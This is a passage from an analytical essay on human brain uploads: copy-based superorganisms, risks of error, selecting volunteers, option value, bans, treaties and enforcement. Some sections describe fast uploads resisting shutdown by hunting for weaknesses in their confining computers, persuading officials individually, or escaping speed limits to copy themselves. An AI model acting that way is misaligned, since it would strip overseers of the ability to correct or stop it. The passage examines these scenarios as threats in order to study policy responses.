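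A superorganism would have an advantage over self-interested uploads, partly because its members would not have to work tired. A company could start a fresh copy from an upload's best moment for every short task and then delete it, much as OpenMind does with Emma. Shulman thinks this might multiply output several times. The company could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. Self-interested uploads would resist this treatment, but a superorganism's members would accept it, and its lower costs would let it outbid everyone else for hardware.

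Some people may already have the attitude needed to accept deletion. Shulman points to the philosophers who think a person would survive the teletransporter. An upload that agreed with them might see deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening. Other uploads might die for the group as soldiers die for a country. However, philosophers' survey answers are weak evidence about how uploads would behave, because endorsing this view in a survey is much easier than accepting deletion a thousand times.

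Regular deletion would also solve the problem of changing values. A government could test one upload's loyalty exhaustively, make millions of copies, and replace each with a fresh one before it could change its mind. Every resident might have such a copy watching them. Shulman points out that this could enforce a democratic constitution or a treaty against dangerous weapons, but could equally create a permanent dictatorship. It could also make war more attractive. A country of individuals would not start a war that killed 90 percent of them, but a superorganism might, because its survivors could restore their numbers in just over three doublings once they had the hardware.

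Hanson answers in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain. Teams and families may be very loyal, but firms are less loyal and nations even less. Copies that do different jobs need to learn different things, and a group that keeps restarting from one saved mind loses most of what its copies learn. He argues that contracts and property rights would bring most of the benefits of cooperation more easily. In the 2008 debate he also objected that even twins fight.

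Hanson's reply is convincing for the economy as a whole, and the evidence from human organisations supports it. It is weaker for soldiers, guards and censors. A guard does not have to invent anything, and a ruler might accept some loss of efficiency in return for complete loyalty. Dictators today need the cooperation of many people who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Copies of one reliable supporter would remove the protection this possible refusal provides, even if superorganisms never dominated ordinary business.

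Copies could also gain power peacefully by voting, if each had a vote. Dearnaley would let an upload and all its copies share the original person's single vote. This would prevent them from outvoting everyone else but would do nothing about the guards.

### Mistakes on a large scale

An upload could keep its conscience, avoid all these pressures and still do terrible harm by accident. It might run a physics experiment it wrongly believed was safe, or reorganise a society for people's own good and find out too late that they hated it. Humans already make such mistakes, but the damage is usually limited by what one person or government can do.

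Some people reply that greater intelligence would make disasters less likely, because a superintelligent upload could foresee more consequences, test its plans more thoroughly and think harder about what it owed to others. This is plausible for many kinds of error. Better engineers build safer bridges, and an upload that experienced 1,000 days for every day that passed could spend a long time checking its work.

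But it would also make far more decisions. A thousand copies running at 1,000 times human speed would have a million years of experience every calendar year. If each of those years carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a calendar year would be about 63 percent. Greater intelligence would have to make each year of experience about 100 times safer to reduce that chance to 1 percent. That may be possible, and most of the copies' work would probably endanger nobody, but safety would have to improve at least as fast as the uploads' activity and power grew.

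Intelligence also does little to prevent a mistake that everybody shares. In 1954 the American hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo was about two and a half times as powerful as expected, and its fallout reached inhabited islands. The bomb's designers, some of the best physicists in the country, had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react. A thousand copies of one physicist would be unlikely to catch such a mistake, since they would all have learned the same thing. Uploading many different people would help, and so would requiring human approval, although humans might be unable to follow the calculations.

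### Choosing the first person to upload

If the first uploads could fill the world with copies of themselves, it would matter a great deal who they were. Shulman hopes that carefully selecting and testing early uploads would give humans more influence over what followed. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy) offers the most detailed proposal for doing this, drawing on the selection of astronauts, DNA donors and the first patients to receive animal organs.

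The researchers would invite volunteers aged 21 to 65 from around the world. Applicants would complete long, tedious personality tests, to discourage anyone who was not serious. A small group would then live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford, so that the team could see how they behaved when they were not trying to impress anyone. The ideal candidate would be happy, charitable and averse to conflict, and would care more about other people's welfare than about power. The researchers would exclude people with violent convictions, brain injuries or certain psychiatric diagnoses, such as antisocial personality disorder. If possible, they would upload several people from different cultures, who could support one another.

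Screening would be better than taking the first billionaire who offered to pay. Someone's past conduct is useful evidence of how they will behave in similar circumstances, so a record of violence is a good reason to reject them. But NASA knew roughly what astronauts would have to do, and nobody has seen how a person behaves when they have a thousand copies and think a thousand times faster. Feygin and her co-authors offer no evidence that personality tests would predict this. A person who wanted power badly enough could also be charming for a year in a shared house. Even preferring people who avoid conflict could backfire, because such an upload might find it hard to refuse its owner's orders.

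Suppose that one volunteer in 100 would abuse great power and that screening rejects 90 percent of those people and nobody else. About one in 1,000 of the volunteers who pass would still be dangerous. If the project uploads one person and makes a million copies, there is a one-in-1,000 chance that all million are dangerous. If it uploads ten people and makes 100,000 copies of each, the chance that at least one group is dangerous rises to about one in 100, but the other nine groups would probably be there to oppose it. Uploading ten people would be safer than uploading one if the groups could restrain one another, but riskier if a single dangerous group could defeat all the rest.

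The selectors would also lose control quickly. They could choose the first ten people, but employers, investors and governments would decide which of the ten to copy, and other laboratories might later choose people by different standards. A kind and principled upload that refused to work for less than a decent wage might have only a few copies after a year, while a more compliant one had millions.

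## Whether the creation of such minds could be reversed

Mistakes in choosing a volunteer or predicting a fast mind's development would matter much less if people could switch the uploads off and start again. Computers and files are easy to destroy, but the difficulties would come from what uploads could do while running, how much people relied on them, and what people might owe them.

### Obstacles to undoing it

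An upload is data, so undoing its creation would require finding every copy. By the memory estimates in the first section, a human upload would fill about 45 to 90 hard drives of 30 terabytes each, which could fit in one cabinet. Running it in secret would be much harder than storing it in secret, because its processors would use as much electricity as several thousand homes, though better computers would gradually reduce that.

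Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, warn that wider use of encryption might make some things easier to hide. They suggest that a digital inspector could search a private computer, report only whether a crime was taking place, and discard its memories of the search. But even if inspectors found every upload, the brain scans and the knowledge of how to use them might survive, and somebody could make more.

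Fast uploads could also resist being switched off. If a government took a week to decide, an upload running at 1,000 times human speed would have the equivalent of about 19 years to prepare. It could search for weaknesses in the computers that confined it, or write a different appeal to every official involved. Persuasion might be harder to guard against than escape, because an official with the authority to leave the machine running would break no rule by doing so.

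Even if uploads did not resist being switched off, people might depend on them too much to do it. Hanson forecasts that humans will retire from nearly all work. After 20 years, few people would know how to run a power grid or a hospital, and training replacements would take years. Bostrom and Shulman add that a country's wealth might consist largely of what its digital minds know. Switching them off would then be an economic disaster, even if they had caused no harm.

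Uploads would also have human allies, including their relatives, employers and investors. A family that talks to an uploaded grandmother every Sunday would probably fight a law to delete her. Bradley and Saad cite a survey in which younger people were more concerned about the suffering of language models, so sympathy for uploads might grow as younger generations replace older ones. If uploads could vote, a law to remove them might need their support. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either restrict the creation of such minds or change the rule of one person, one vote.

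If uploads have moral status, deleting one may be killing. Bradley and Saad compare deleting Emma, a competent upload who threatens nobody yet, to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could cause a catastrophe if misused. They add that death might be a greater loss for her than for a human, since she might otherwise live indefinitely.

Moral status would remain an obstacle even if every upload were friendly and obedient. The members of the superorganisms that Shulman describes would accept deletion for the good of the group, but their willingness would not show that they lost nothing by it, and it would be especially poor evidence of consent if their makers had trained it into them. Strict limits on speed, numbers and network access could delay hidden copies, resistance, economic dependence and a large upload vote, but the moral obstacle would exist from the first day,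 because even a single upload might be someone it would be wrong to delete.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Two 1974 economics papers, one by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and the other by Claude Henry, showed that uncertainty gives people an extra reason to postpone decisions they cannot undo. The value of being able to learn more before committing is called quasi-option value, or simply option value.

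The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that could become farmland. The value of the crops is known, but the forest might contain valuable genetic information. The owner can wait and clear the forest next year, but cannot get the same forest back after clearing it. Clearing it now is therefore justified only if it is better than waiting to learn more and then choosing, which is a harder test than being better than preserving the forest forever.

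The same reasoning applies to uploads if nobody can undo their creation. Suppose that creating them is worth +100 with probability 0.8 and −200 with probability 0.2, and that waiting costs 10. The expected values are:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Create uploads now | 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 | 40 |
| Wait, and learn which outcome would occur | 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 − 10 | 70 |
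| Wait, and learn nothing | 40 − 10 | 30 |

Waiting helps only because people may learn that the outcome would be bad and decide not to create uploads. If waiting reveals the outcome with probability q, its expected value is 30 + 40q, which is more than 40 only when q is above one in four. The argument for delay therefore depends on whether people could still learn about the outcome under a ban.

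Whether to create uploads now or wait also depends on how much harm people could undo. If they could stop a bad outcome after losing 50 instead of 200, creating uploads now would be worth 70, the same as waiting and learning everything.

Other factors in a decision may matter more than option value. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest, but mattered much less than how the researchers valued the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. The same could be true of uploads. If the bad outcome were valued at −2,000, creating them now would have an expected value of −320, which would be enough reason to reject it without considering option value.

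### What people could learn during a ban

Economists who study new technologies disagree about whether society can learn enough about the risks just by waiting. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume that society learns about the risks as time passes, and conclude that adoption should start slowly and speed up later. If the possible damage is proportional to the technology's benefits, a technology that promises faster growth should be adopted more slowly.

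Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, considers harms that appear only when people use the technology, so people may learn nothing by waiting. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, does damage of 3 in each if it turns out to be harmful, and the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. In his model, if people can abandon the technology after the first period, full adoption is worthwhile if the chance of harm is below about 49 percent. If they cannot abandon it, they should adopt it fully at once only if the chance is below about 21 percent.

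People could learn some of what they need to know about uploads without uploading a person. Laboratories could test whether an emulated mouse matched recordings from the living animal and kept its habits for years. Engineers could test whether limits on computers withstood attacks by fast software. But experiments on mice could not show whether a decent person would stay decent after a thousand years of experience, or how voters would treat an uploaded neighbour.

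This is a good reason to prefer a narrow ban to a broad one. A law that stopped brain mapping and animal emulation as well as human emulation would prevent much of the learning that makes delay worthwhile, and more would be lost by waiting. The result would be closer to the 30 in the table than to the 70.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine the two kinds of learning. In their model, a company chooses how far to expand a technology in each period and can never reduce its scale. The company may know more than the regulator and may care too little about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology's scale in each period and changes as evidence arrives, gives the regulator the best worst-case guarantee. Under such a limit, a regulator might permit one upload at human speed, then ten, then a hundred, stopping if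 anything went wrong.

The proof assumes that the company cannot exceed the limit, so it does not apply if uploads can escape and copy themselves. The limit keeps the first step's effects on society small, but if the first upload is a person, the regulator has already created somebody it may have no right to delete.

### Deaths during the wait

Delay also causes irreversible harm, since people who die during a ban cannot benefit when it ends. The OECD notes a similar problem in climate policy. Governments that wait for better science avoid spending money they could not recover, but they also allow warming they may be unable to reverse.

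Bostrom (2026) makes the most detailed argument of this kind in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, though he writes about AI rather than uploads specifically. He compares creating superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the probability of failure, creating superintelligence immediately raises life expectancy when

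(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. The threshold depends heavily on the size of the benefit. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the risk while people continue to die. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the annual death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch under the formula is when the risk falls to about 19 percent. That means waiting about nine years if the risk starts at 50 percent, and eight months if it starts at 20 percent. If research cuts the risk by only 1 percent a year, the formula favors an immediate launch even at a 50 percent risk, because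 waiting would reduce the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime.

More elaborate versions give less weight to the distant future, allow for better lives after success, or assume that people dislike gambling with their lives. These changes affect the best delay, but it is seldom very long. Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful after a capable system exists but before its owners put it into wide use, because researchers could then study the system itself. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

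In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and so treats the years they would lose as the only harm of human extinction. He also thinks most people would reject such gambles if asked, and he criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. Häggström would require the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone created superintelligence.

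These objections are serious. Bostrom explicitly leaves future generations for later work, but a government could not leave them out of its decision. The 97 percent figure is the point at which average life expectancy breaks even, which does not make it an acceptable level of risk. An average also doesn't show who bears the losses. A policy that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years would produce about the same average life expectancy as doing nothing.

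Bostrom's model applies only partly to uploads. He mentions uploading as a further way to lengthen life but leaves it out of his calculation. He also sets aside digital minds with moral status, so the calculation doesn't include the wrong of deleting one. And he assumes that everybody benefits, whereas an upload at human speed lengthens at most one life. If uploading gave 1,400 years to one person in 100 and left everybody else with 40, average life expectancy would be 53.6 years, and the break-even risk would fall from 97 percent to about 25 percent. The other 99 people would share the risk but gain nothing.

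Superintelligent uploads might discover cures for everyone, which would bring the benefit closer to the one in Bostrom's model. But designed AI is much further advanced and might find the same cures sooner. If it did, a ban on uploads alone would cause far fewer deaths. Bostrom accepts that better medicine would justify waiting longer. He suggests that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because fewer people would die in that time than in ten years at present death rates.

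His advice to pause late would mean stopping after the first human emulation worked but before anyone copied it or sped it up. That would be the best time to learn, but researchers would be experimenting on something that might be a person.

### Computing power that accumulates

A ban on uploads would not stop computers from improving, so the first upload after a long ban might run faster and in many more copies than one created earlier. This adapts an argument about AI from *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), where "singularity" means an intelligence explosion, in which intelligent machines help create still more intelligent ones.

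Sandberg explains the argument in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If a lack of computing power holds AI back, the first human-level system will use nearly all the hardware its makers can afford, and the number of copies can grow only as fast as they get more. If researchers instead don't know how to write the software, computers will keep improving while they work it out. When they succeed, there will be enough spare hardware to run many copies or very fast ones immediately. Sandberg calls this a hardware overhang and says that it applies to brain emulation too, if neuroscience is the obstacle.

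Neuroscience is the main obstacle now, so some overhang is likely even without a ban, and a ban would add to it. If the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two years, it would grow about a thousandfold during a 20-year ban. This danger led Eckersley and Sandberg to prefer early emulation.

Growing computing power would also make a ban more fragile. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between two rivals to pause the development of designed AI. The side that is behind would need 12 months to catch up with the leader at the start, but only 5.74 months after both sides had kept the agreement for 24 months. These figures do not transfer directly to uploads, but growing computing power would also shorten the time available to respond if someone broke a ban on uploading.

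Faster progress after a ban would not necessarily be more dangerous overall. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that the overall danger depends on how risk changes with speed. If doubling the speed of development doubles the monthly risk, the total risk from the development steps stays the same, because they take half as many months. Laboratories also spend less time at each dangerous stage, which reduces the risk. But if doubling the speed quadruples the monthly risk, the total risk from the steps doubles.

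The risk from uploads would probably rise faster than the speed at which they are introduced. People need time to notice a problem, agree on a response and carry it out, and better computers do little to shorten an election or a court case. A society with two years to adjust to its first thousand uploads could correct mistakes that it might not even notice if it had only a week.

The overhang is a good argument against a ban that ends suddenly, but a much weaker one against a ban that is replaced by limits on speed and copies, because spare computers are dangerous only if uploads can use them. *Why early singularities are softer* also considers slowing improvements in hardware, which Sandberg thought would be very hard to arrange. Limits on uploads would restrict fewer people, but governments would have to enforce them when companies had the most to gain from breaking them.

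### Bans that never end

A temporary ban might become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Bostrom calls the result a "permaban" and compares the people in charge to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. Each time the ban is due to end, the danger is immediate and the benefits are distant, so they extend it.

Postponement could become endless even if everyone made consistent plans. Healthy middle-aged people have time to wait a few decades. By then, another group of healthy people is in charge, and they have time to wait too. Bostrom thinks competition between countries would probably prevent this, but a single world authority would face no such competition.

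Reversibility favours a ban, because a later government could repeal it but could not be sure of removing uploads that had spread. Repeal would come too late for people who died waiting to be uploaded, however, and a world authority strong enough to enforce a ban might also be strong enough to resist repeal. An expiry date would reduce the danger of the ban becoming permanent, because governments would have to agree to renew it rather than to end it. But an expiry date would also make the ban more likely to lapse because of a political dispute unrelated to safety.

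### Storing an upload instead of deleting it

A government could stop an upload without deleting it by pausing the program and saving its complete state, then decide later what to do. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving early AI systems so that society can compensate them once it is safe to do so. They also think that an emulation could continue a person's life much as waking from a coma does. If so, a paused upload would be like a patient in a coma who did not age.

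The theory of option value supports storing uploads rather than deleting them, because deletion is irreversible. The government could restart a stored upload if scientists later showed that uploads were conscious, or delete it without harming anyone if they showed that uploads were not. Storing an upload would also be cheap compared with running it. At an assumed $20 a terabyte, the drives for one upload would cost about $26,000 to $52,000. Drives for a million would cost $26 billion to $52 billion, though copies that had only recently separated might share most of their data and so need less storage.

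Pausing an upload could still wrong it. It would not notice time passing, but it might wake to find that its children were old or dead. If it had done nothing wrong, an indefinite pause would resemble imprisonment without trial, and a promise to restart it would offer little protection if no one had a duty to keep it. An upload that was never restarted would lose as much as one that was deleted.

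Storage would also preserve whatever made the upload dangerous. Anyone who stole the file and had enough hardware could run it again, perhaps in thousands of copies. Bostrom and Shulman point out that software piracy could amount to kidnapping when the software is a mind. Guards would have to protect the file from both theft and destruction, and extra backups made in case of fire would give thieves more copies to steal.

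Pausing would work best for a few uploads on computers that the government already controlled. It would not recover hidden copies or replace the work of uploads that an economy depended on. A law could make pausing more dependable by requiring developers to test it before allowing any copying. The law could also appoint an independent guardian for each stored upload and set dates on which a court had to consider restarting it. Developers might also make confused early versions, and storing these would at least leave a chance of repairing them later.

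## How a ban could be written and enforced

Appointing guardians for stored uploads would require a law, as would any limit on speed, copying or enhancement. As of December 2026, no country or American state appears to have a law against emulating a human brain or creating a superintelligence, although the Statement on Superintelligence calls for governments to prohibit creating one.

Slicing up a living person's brain to scan it would be homicide in most countries, even with the person's consent, so a surgeon would generally have to wait until the patient was dead. But once a scan existed, no law would specifically forbid its owner to run it.

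### Laws that deny personhood

American states have started to legislate on a different question, whether AI can be a legal person. Legal persons can hold rights and duties, and they include companies as well as people. Idaho went first, in 2022. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) quotes its statute, which denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, had warned her colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. North Dakota followed in April 2023, according to Bloomberg Law's *US States Target AI With a Medley of Regulatory Measures* (2023). Utah's law dates from May 2024, according to AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024).

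More states may join them. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), published in The Regulatory Review, reports that Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts bills in twelve states and lists Tennessee's as the fourth to pass, though The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in June 2026. Ohio's bill would go further than Idaho's law by declaring AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes", in a clause quoted in *Ohio House Bill 469*. That would decide by statute whether AI systems are sentient, a question philosophers and scientists have not settled.

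None of the three laws in Idaho, North Dakota and Utah forbids creating an upload. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2026) bars government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. A company in Salt Lake City could run ten thousand uploads without breaking that law. The law might even remove a reason for caution, since deleting an upload could lead to a murder charge only if the upload were a legal person.

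It is also unclear whether these laws cover uploads. A court could treat an upload as AI or as an inanimate object, both of which are on Utah's list. The upload's lawyer would argue that the upload is the same human being who signed the consent form.

### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed text for a ban is a draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Every member country would promise not to develop superintelligence "by any means". The United States and China would form the first executive council, and each could veto its decisions. The restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had a many-year record of solving alignment problems. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet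 have the will to sign the treaty.

The treaty has four main sets of rules:

- **Training.** Nobody could train an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took. Training with more than 10²² would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on the site.
- **Chips.** Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.
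- **Inspections.** Inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun a facility's declared work to check that the declaration was true. A country would have 24 hours to open a suspected site, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year.
- **Research.** Governments would monitor or prohibit work on better training methods and more efficient AI chips.

An upload would easily meet the treaty's definition of AI, which covers any computational system that performs tasks requiring "cognition, planning, learning" or action in the world. It would count as a superintelligence only if it could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". One person's upload running at human speed could not do that, but a much faster or enhanced one might. The definition leaves unclear whether a thousand ordinary copies would count if they could do together what none could do alone.

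The limit on chips would cover uploads more reliably. Sixteen H100s have 1.28 terabytes of memory, while a human emulation would need 1,300 to 2,600 terabytes by the estimates in the first section, at least a thousand times as much. Even a mouse emulation, at one to two terabytes, would be close to the limit. A laboratory would therefore have to declare any computers it used to run a human upload, but the treaty would not necessarily forbid the upload.

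Whether the treaty would restrict an upload might depend on whether the upload could learn. The treaty lets people run existing AI systems but restricts training, which it defines as any computation that optimises an AI's parameters through search or learning. An upload that forms memories changes the strength of its connections, so a strict inspector could treat its whole life as a training run. If a human neuron takes as much computation to simulate as a mouse neuron, an upload running at human speed would perform between 2.6 × 10¹⁶ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. On the strict reading, it would need the inspectors' approval after between eight hours and four and a half days, and would become illegal after between 34 days and 15 months. The drafters are very unlikely to have intended this, so a treaty meant to govern uploads would need to say whether learning from experience counts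 as training.

Brain mapping could continue at first, but in their notes Scher and colleagues list connectomics among the fields the treaty might restrict later if the work seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could extend the research limits for 30 days without waiting for the executive council. Laboratories that map brains for medical reasons could therefore lose permission suddenly, and similar uncertainty disrupted stem cell research.

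### Where a law could draw the line

A ban on uploading itself would have to specify when a brain model becomes a human emulation. No scientific fact settles this, but a somewhat arbitrary limit can still work if it is clear. Since 1990, British law has forbidden researchers to grow a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Mary Warnock, who chaired the committee that proposed the limit, pointed out that anyone can count the days.

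A legislator could similarly cap the number of human neurons in any running model. A cap of 1 percent of a human brain would allow 860 million neurons, about 12 times as many as a mouse has. Medical researchers could model large circuits, and surgeons could replace damaged tissue up to the same limit, but nobody could run a whole person. The cap would have to apply to all neurons modelled on human brains, however many people they came from. Otherwise a company could average thousands of volunteers, as OpenMind does to make Emma, and argue that the result was nobody's brain.

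The 1 percent cap is only an example. The right figure must be well below half, because some children who lose one side of the brain to surgery grow up able to talk, study and work. A laboratory might also evade the cap by training a smaller network to do the work of many neurons, so the law would need to cover such substitutes.

### What inspectors could monitor

Uploading a human would leave more physical traces than most software projects. The table uses the estimates from earlier sections and an assumed storage price of $20 per terabyte.

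| What to monitor | Why it might reveal uploading | How a laboratory might avoid notice |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tissue | The laboratory needs a whole, well-preserved human brain | Brain banks already keep many brains for medical research |
| Scanning equipment | A brain has about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. If a microscope could image one a day, scanning a brain in ten years would take about 330 microscopes | Biologists and chip makers use similar microscopes |
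| Stored scans | The raw images would fill 2 to 2.8 billion terabytes, on drives costing $40–56 billion | It could trace the neurons and delete images as it went |
| Large computers | Running the upload takes about 4,500 to 9,000 processors and as much electricity as several thousand homes | It could run the upload inside a much larger data centre that does ordinary work |

Scanning is the best stage to monitor because it is slow and expensive and has to happen before anyone can run the upload. The finished file fits in one cabinet, so inspectors who missed the first human scan might never get as good a chance to enforce the ban.

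Computers will get harder to monitor as they improve. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with the power of 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect anything below 100 to be difficult to find. The first human upload might therefore be just large enough to find on today's hardware. If the memory in each processor doubled every two years, the number of processors needed to run it would fall below 100 in 11 to 13 years, well before the dates most forecasts give for working human uploads. Inspectors would then have to track chips from the factory, as the draft treaty proposes, because searching for large buildings would no longer be enough.

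A limit on hardware could also enforce a ban on speeding up or copying uploads. Both need extra hardware, so a licence that allowed each upload a fixed amount of computing power would restrict them. Inspectors could check this without reading anyone's thoughts, but they would have to adjust the allowance whenever somebody found a more efficient way to run an emulation.

### Joy and Kurzweil on giving up technology

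A common objection is that no government could enforce a ban like this without intolerable surveillance. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (Wired, 2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, nonetheless argued that the only realistic choice was relinquishment, which meant "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He feared genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products might reproduce themselves, and because people might be able to misuse them with knowledge alone, without rare materials such as plutonium. He thought defensive shields would fail or be dangerous themselves. He also warned against pursuing near immortality without considering how much it would add to the risk of extinction.

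Joy expected verification to be difficult but possible, and hardest where forbidden work closely resembled legitimate work. He thought inspections would have to be like those for biological weapons, but on an unprecedented scale, and that people would lose some privacy and freedom. Scientists would need a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath, along with the courage to report violations.

In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) replied that these technologies were inevitable and should be managed through ethical guidelines and oversight. In MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, he argued that abandoning whole fields would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people, such as terrorists. He also held that only a totalitarian state could enforce such a broad ban, but he accepted narrow ones, such as an agreement not to build tiny machines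 that could reproduce in the wild.

Kurzweil's objection is strong against a ban on scanning and mapping, since thousands of laboratories use the tools, but much weaker against a ban on running human emulations. At least for now, no terrorist group could hide hundreds of microscopes and thousands of processors. A government could, so a secret military programme is the underground work legislators have most reason to fear.

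Inspections help enforce a ban, but cheating by a determined government remains a serious danger. Joy's favourite precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, together with the 1972 convention that banned them. That convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The 1993 convention on chemical weapons does have inspectors, and by 2023 its members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, although Syria had hidden some of its weapons and used them.

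How much surveillance a ban required would depend on how much hardware an upload needed. At present, inspectors could leave ordinary computer owners alone. If an upload could one day run on a few household machines, enforcement would mean searching homes, and Kurzweil's warning about totalitarian control would be hard to answer. Scher and colleagues raise the same worry about designed AI, and would restrict research partly so that nobody ever has to monitor consumer computers.

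Some people who study the risks of AI also support regulation. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, listed it among the most promising medium-term responses. They also listed merging with machines, which a ban on uploading would restrict.

### What earlier bans achieved

Scientists and governments have tried to stop several kinds of research in biology before it went too far.

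| Research | The restriction | Who complied | Why they complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientists paused some experiments in 1974 and agreed on safety guidelines at Asilomar, California, in 1975 | Nearly all researchers, voluntarily | The field was small, the pause was short and public funders adopted the rules |
| Human reproductive cloning | Dozens of countries forbid it. A 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning is not binding | Apparently everybody | It would be dangerous for mother and child, and few people want it |
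| Heritable gene editing | More than 70 countries prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Nearly everybody, but He Jiankui broke the rules in China in 2018 | The technique is unsafe, and parents can usually avoid passing on a disease in other ways |
| Mirror life, meaning cells built from mirror images of natural molecules | In December 2024, 38 scientists called on researchers not to create it | Nobody is known to have made any | Mirror bacteria might escape immune defences, and nobody can make them yet |

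These cases show that a ban can hold for decades, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Hardly anybody lost much by giving up cloning. A ban on uploading would deny some dying people what they see as their only chance of survival, and a ban on copying would deny companies a very cheap source of skilled labour. AI companies with similar sums at stake ignored the 2023 call for a six-month pause.

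One violation of an uploading ban could also do much more harm than illegal gene editing. He Jiankui's gene-editing experiments led to the birth of three children, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. The owner of one illegal upload could make a million copies of it with enough hardware. Scher and colleagues make a similar point about nuclear weapons. The treaty against their spread probably kept the number of nuclear states down, yet India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired them. The world might be able to tolerate those four exceptions, but even one violation of a ban on superintelligence could be too many.

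Brain emulation resembles recombinant DNA research in the 1970s in one helpful way, since fewer than 500 people work on it directly. They could agree now not to run a human emulation, and they would give up nothing because they cannot run one yet. The scientists who warned about mirror life also acted before anyone could create it, and some of them had worked towards creating it. They wanted research on mirror-image molecules to continue because it may produce useful drugs. An agreement on uploading could likewise allow brain mapping to continue. It would not bind a government or a rich company that hired people from outside the field, but it could give legislators a rule that the experts already accepted.

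### An upload that asks to keep running

Suppose a company breaks a ban by uploading a dying engineer called Daniel. Police raid the data centre and find one upload running at human speed. It remembers Daniel's wedding, says it is frightened and asks them not to switch it off.

The best argument for deleting an illegal upload is deterrence. If illegal uploads were allowed to survive, dying people would have a strong reason to break the law, because doing so could save them and a prison sentence would do little to deter someone with a month to live.

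Yet deletion is hard to justify, whoever the upload is. If it is Daniel, his crime was agreeing to an illegal medical procedure, and no decent legal system would execute him for that. If it is somebody new, it has committed no crime. Deleting it would harm nobody only if it is unconscious, and nobody can tell from its plea whether it is conscious.

Gene editing offers a better model. China punished He Jiankui for editing the genes of human embryos, but took no action against the children born from them. Similarly, a court could imprison the company's managers and fine its investors while protecting the upload. That would still deter people, because nobody can upload himself without a large team, whose members would expect to be alive afterward to face punishment.

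The court would then have to decide who should pay. If each processor rented for $2 an hour, running Daniel at human speed would cost about $79 million to $158 million a year, more than any health service spends on one patient. Running him at a tenth of human speed would cost about a tenth as much. He would notice no difference in himself, but his wife would age ten years for every year he experienced. The court could instead order the company to pay for secure storage until computers were cheaper, and set a date for restarting him.

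Laws that deny personhood would complicate protecting uploads, but they need not prevent it. Utah's courts could not recognise Daniel's upload as a person, but they cannot recognise a dog as one either, and cruelty to dogs is a crime there. A legislature could protect uploads in the same way. Ohio's bill would make that harder, because a law against cruelty makes little sense for something the state has declared unable to feel. The draft treaty would also need changing, because it would let the executive council disable chips whose use inspectors could not verify, and its article on chip use has no exception for a computer that might be running a person.

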